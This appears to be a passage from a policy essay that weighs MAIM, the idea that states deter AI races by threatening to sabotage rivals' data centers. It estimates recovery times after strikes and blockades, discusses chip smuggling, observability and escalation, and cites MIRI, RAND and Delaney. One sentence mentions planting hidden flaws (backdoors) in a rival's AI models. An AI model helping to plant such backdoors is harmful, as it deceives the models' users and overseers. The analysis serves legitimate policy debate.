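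The developer does need a chip supplier. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Bombing data centers would not damage these companies' factories, so a developer whose suppliers would still sell to it could order replacements and wait its turn.

A state that could not buy chips would have great difficulty making them. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. This took more than four years even though TSMC was the most experienced company in the business and could buy any equipment it wanted. A country under export controls would have neither advantage. How long it would take such a country is an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists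 it among the questions governments need answered.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years." Such a blockade would probably be effective even without a strike. A developer that kept all its chips but could not buy more would fall about seven months behind for every year of the blockade. Ten months without deliveries would set it back six months, as much as losing 74% of its hardware and resuming growth immediately.

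Combining a strike with a blockade does the most damage:

| What happens after a 90% loss | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| The developer buys back all its lost hardware within a year, then grows normally | 7 months |
| Growth resumes at once from the surviving tenth | 10 months |
| No new chips for one year, then normal growth | 17 months |
| No new chips for two years, then normal growth | 2 years |
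| No new chips for five years, then normal growth | 3.8 years |

An attacker might struggle to block chip supplies without hurting itself. If it stopped production in Taiwan, for instance, its own developers would also run short, unless it had another source.

Stockpiled chips could replace some of the lost hardware. Iran's stored centrifuges helped it recover from the 2021 power cut at Natanz in at most four and a half months. But if hardware needs grow fivefold a year, a reserve as large as today's entire fleet would meet only a fifth of next year's needs. Stored chips would also earn nothing, so a company is unlikely to keep many, though a government that expected a war might.

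Renting chips abroad is a better option. Nuclear programs have no equivalent, because nobody rents enrichment halls to a country that has just been bombed. An AI developer can send its weights abroad in half an hour and start work on another company's chips. Chinese companies have already used foreign chips to get around export controls. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained models there on rented servers. A bombed developer could do the same if it found enough spare capacity and the host government allowed it. That government would have reason to hesitate, since data centers in its country might become targets.

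New chips also need buildings and power. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days in 2024 to build its first data center in Memphis, which held 100,000 Nvidia chips. It saved time by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. Other developers wait years for a grid connection or large transformers. A bombed developer might keep its grid connection, which would help, but the little evidence from actual strikes suggests that repairs are slow. Six months after the first attack, Amazon had restored only a few of its services in the Gulf, despite being one of the world's richest companies. The war was still going on, so the delay may have been due more to the danger of a second strike than to the difficulty of the work. In both cases, "resuming growth at once" is a best case for the developer.

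### Iraq's position, with a moving target

A developer that lost its data centers and could not import chips would be in a position like Iraq's under sanctions after 1991, with its experts alive but its equipment hard to replace.

One advantage an AI developer would have over Iraq is that better methods reduce the hardware needed for a given model. Iraq's engineers could have built faster centrifuges, but no discovery could have reduced the separative work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium. Under an embargo, an AI developer could keep improving its methods with the chips it had, and its staff could keep practicing on them.

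In another respect, an AI developer in a race would be worse off than Iraq, because it has to match its rivals. Under an embargo it loses ground to them every year, however good its staff are. Iraq could have started late and still reached its goal, because a bomb of the 1945 type still works as a weapon. Sanctions could therefore keep a state from dominating AI without preventing it from building models that are dangerous in other ways, such as by helping to design biological weapons.

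Embargoes also leak. Iraq earned billions of dollars in illicit income under sanctions, and chips are easier to smuggle than centrifuge parts because many buyers have a legitimate use for them. Even a modest leak would help the embargoed developer. If it could double its hardware each year while its rivals increased theirs fivefold, it would fall about 4 months further behind each year instead of 7.

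### How often would the attacker have to strike?

One strike only delays a developer. At the frontier's rate of growth, a developer that lost 90% of its hardware would be back at its old level after 10 months. To keep it below that level, the attacker would have to destroy 90% of its hardware every 10 months.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think even repeated strikes would eventually stop working, because researchers can improve algorithms and chip designs without a large cluster in any particular place. As these gains accumulate and developers learn to train a model across many sites, a developer could move beyond today's frontier without a big data center. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence can slow AI but probably cannot stop it permanently.

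Suppose training a certain model takes 100,000 chips today, and efficiency triples every year. After four years the same job would take about 1,200 chips, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, it would take fewer than 80 chips, which would fit in three cabinets. An attacker who wanted to stop a rival from training that model would have to find and destroy ever smaller groups of chips. This is a rough calculation, because some efficient methods may not work on so few chips, but the number needed would clearly fall.

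However, the same gains help developers with large data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that the most advanced AI may continue to need large clusters that are fairly easy to monitor. A developer with 1,200 hidden chips in 2030 might match the best model of 2026, but it would still be far behind a rival that had kept its data centers. Strikes could therefore stay effective for longer at stopping one state from pulling ahead, which is MAIM's purpose, than at keeping a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach.

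A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states could agree to keep their compute in large clusters even when they no longer had to, so that they could still sabotage each other. The agreement would need inspections to make sure that nobody was hiding chips, and states that could agree on that much might not need the threat of sabotage.

Barnett and Scher see a similar limit. They argue that the threat of sabotage can keep AI progress slow only while states can see each other's projects and easily disrupt them. States can probably do both now, since training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that may not last. Security also has to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to look inside and interfere.

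If sabotage has to continue for years, it must keep working after the victim adapts. Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja's example, gives little reason to expect that it would. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites and kept digging into a mountain, much as Iraq hid its nuclear work better after 1981. A bombed AI developer would have the same reason to scatter its chips and stop publishing, so a second strike would probably be harder than the first.

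### Counting what is left

An attacker can't tell how long a strike will delay a developer without knowing how much of its hardware survived. If 30% survived instead of 10%, the delay would be 5 months instead of 10. Satellites can show that a data center has burned, but not how many chips the developer had moved out or was renting abroad under another company's name. They also can't show how much the developer's methods have improved, which affects the delay just as much.

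AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states watching each other's progress toward superintelligence, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could push states into striking too early, but they say this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They say MAIM would reduce the danger through inspections and ways of verifying where chips are. They are right that states would spy on and fear each other in any case, but a policy of attacking when a rival seems to make a certain kind of progress makes mistakes about that progress more dangerous.

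### Would the threat stop anyone?

In an earlier RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state threatened with an attack on its AI program may as well carry on, because the worst the attack could do is destroy the program, which the state would also lose by giving in.

The possibility of a quick recovery strengthens their objection. A state that stops all progress falls a year behind for every year it waits, while one that carries on and suffers a strike might lose only 10 months. If a strike is the only penalty, a state that stops for longer than that would lose more time than one that carries on. Only repeated strikes, a long blockade or the danger of a wider war could make the threat frightening enough to make a state stop. A state might accept a slowdown more easily if its rivals slowed down too, because it would not fall behind them.

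Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Attackers could increase the pressure gradually and focus it on the riskiest methods, which would push the developer toward safer ones. Protecting data centers would also take money the developer could have spent on research. If it hardened its sites and rejected all talks, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a means of pressure, but it is a weaker claim than the original idea of a standoff in which nobody dares to try. The reply appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, though the same publication also ran the criticism about visibility.

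In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates MAIM's chances of success if the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of success.

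The percentages are personal judgments, but Delaney's six-month threshold can be compared with the arithmetic. To meet it, China would have to destroy about 74% of the hardware of leading US developers if the United States could resume growth at once. Whether China could do so without nuclear weapons is disputed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland by conventional means. Delaney argues that compute is concentrated in few places and fairly easy to sabotage. Both could be right if a few sites hold most of the chips suitable for the largest training runs and hundreds of smaller sites hold enough to begin recovering.

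Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from cyberattacks and cut cables, through the assassination of researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse from such explosions would wreck electronics across the country, which he thinks could set AI back by years. It would also destroy much of the power grid, and the attack would risk nuclear war. Governments are therefore least likely to risk the attacks that would cause the longest delays.

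A cyberattack might delay an AI developer very little. The chips would still work, so if the attack ruined a three-month training run on its last day, the developer would lose three months at most, and less if it had saved earlier copies of the model. Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran recovered within about a year. Delaney mentions that China could also plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then not trust its own models for military work, which could delay their use for a long time without delaying their training.

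### Escalation

Even a limited strike could start a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter without a precise red line, citing similar American warnings and the fact that no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if vague nuclear threats protect the power grid, they could also protect data centers, and China might not dare to make the attacks that MAIM relies on.

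Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI systems become good at finding and fixing software flaws, developers' defenses may defeat cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving only missiles. A government might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model there. They do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war, and they could not determine which risk was greater.

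Wildeford and Delaney also thought that states would be slow to attack data centers because the world regards AI training as normal and attacks on it as unacceptable. Events have weakened this argument. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026). Still, Iran was already at war and was retaliating for attacks on its own territory. It was not trying to prevent superintelligence, and it had no nuclear weapons. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether China or the United States would bomb the other's data centers in peacetime.

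### Making the loss smaller

RAND's researchers would rather make such strikes less worthwhile. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and also disperse, hide and harden their data centers and keep spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and does not try to limit the pace of progress.

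Dispersing the hardware can shorten the delay considerably. If it reduced the share destroyed in a strike from 90% to 45%, and growth resumed at once, the delay would fall from 10 months to less than 3. An attacker would have little reason to risk a war for such a short delay.

Mazarr also doubts that a few months would be decisive. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its practical use. If so, no single moment would give one side complete dominance, and an attacker would gain little by delaying its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite because they think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Nobody has run a recursion, so neither side has observed one.

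Supporters of MAIM therefore want data centers to remain visible and vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening them could look like a drastic escalation, whereas RAND's researchers want them to survive. Developers have their own reason to resist hardening, because it is expensive. Large data centers are difficult to put underground because they produce so much heat, and spreading the chips across scattered sites slows training because they have to exchange data over long distances. The underground assembly hall that Iran was building to replace what it lost in an explosion was still unfinished five years after the blast. A developer that lost 90% of its hardware and waited that long for a bunker before installing new chips would end up almost four years behind, so it would probably do better to rebuild above ground and risk another strike.
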